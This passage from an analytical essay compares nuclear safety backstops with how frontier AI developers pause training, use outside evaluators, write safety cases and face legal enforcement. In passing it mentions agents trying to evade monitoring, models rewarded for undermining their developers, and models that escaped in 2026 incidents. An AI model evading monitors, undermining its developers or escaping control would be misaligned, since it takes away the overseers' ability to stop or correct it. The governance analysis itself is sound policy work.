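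There are two replies. First, nuclear regulation does deal with intelligent opponents, as in the American rules on losing a large area of a plant to an explosion. Second, a backstop doesn't have to outwit the model if it removes something the model needs, as Control Room does with computing. Both replies support putting the most effort into controls that work outside the model. They give less reassurance about monitoring, because an agent can try to evade it.

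People are also a shared cause of failure, because the same company trains the model, writes its safeguards and judges whether they are adequate, under the same deadlines. Outside evaluators can help, and OpenAI signed agreements with four on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems.

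Apollo is to send a team of six for four months. The team will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave confidential material out of its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi approves of the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

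### Pausing, and deciding when to resume

A developer can also stop training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced on 18 August that the company had paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for results. The pause lasted two weeks and covered the latest models intended for release, while the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It acted without waiting for proof, as a backstop requires.

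After the September incident OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. It has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. In November Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve the protection of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how far the model does what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company will wait longer if the improvements are still inadequate in January.

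The companies gave up time in a close race to make these pauses, but the pauses were entirely at their discretion. Developers had earlier published safety policies that set conditions for halting development, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes, but they can rewrite those policies. Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical level needs sufficient safeguards even during development. An internal group recommends the safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a committee of the board.

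An outsider also can't easily check the reason for a pause. 刘 reports that some observers suspected the real reason was marketing or a training run that was going badly. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race whose pace Amodei proposed to govern. One company's pause doesn't affect the others. OpenAI released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, a day before it described its policy of holding models back (Exame, *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*, 2026).

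OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, tries to make the decision to resume training less arbitrary. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Feakins describes safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy, so OpenAI was extending the idea from deployment to training. The guidelines cover only frontier reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

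By November, a research job that uses a model as an agent needed an approved safety case before it could start. This is a useful check, but OpenAI does the approving, and a safety case belongs to the half of the nuclear approach that relies on arguing that something won't go wrong. Even with a good safety case, the stop button and the isolated cluster are still needed in case the argument is mistaken.

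Anthropic is trying a measure closer to a deterministic rule. When it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making the next one more capable. Staff may still use it for safety and security work if internal checks allow. The wait applies however safe the model seems, so triggering it requires no risk estimate. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports the comparison with a control rod, which slows a chain reaction. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which suggests he regards the 14 days as a start.

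### What anyone can compel

The NRC could order every American plant to prepare for a long blackout because it licenses them all. No American agency licenses the training or release of AI models, so most of the measures above depend on promises from developers.

| Measure | What it provides | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | The Commission, through fines |
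| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | The state's attorney general |
| White House Accord of September 2026 | Companies agree to independent assessment of their safety controls | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
| Company pauses, waiting periods and stop systems | Whatever the company decides | The company, unless its framework makes them enforceable in California |

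The last row shows how a voluntary promise can become partly binding. Once a company's published framework includes a promise to pause, California can penalise the company for breaking it, which also gives the company a reason to promise less. In May OpenAI published a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond current law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal use only where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

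The European power to withdraw a model is the closest equivalent in existing law to a nuclear regulator's power to shut down a plant. It would have been little help in 2026, because the models that escaped were mostly still in research, and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Regulators also can't use it to retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

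Amodei's proposal would fill much of this gap. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could go further in most areas. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi disputes the proposal's premise that careful operation can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, and considers Anthropic's own standards far too low.

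That disagreement is partly about probability, but legislators could act without settling it. Like the FLEX order, a law could require every frontier developer to show an outside inspector that it can stop any model within a set time, that the stop works when the monitoring is down, and that staff have practised it. OpenAI built such a stop within four months of the Hugging Face incident, whereas the NRC gave American operators more than four years to comply fully with the FLEX order. For AI, passing the law is therefore likely to take longer than complying with it.
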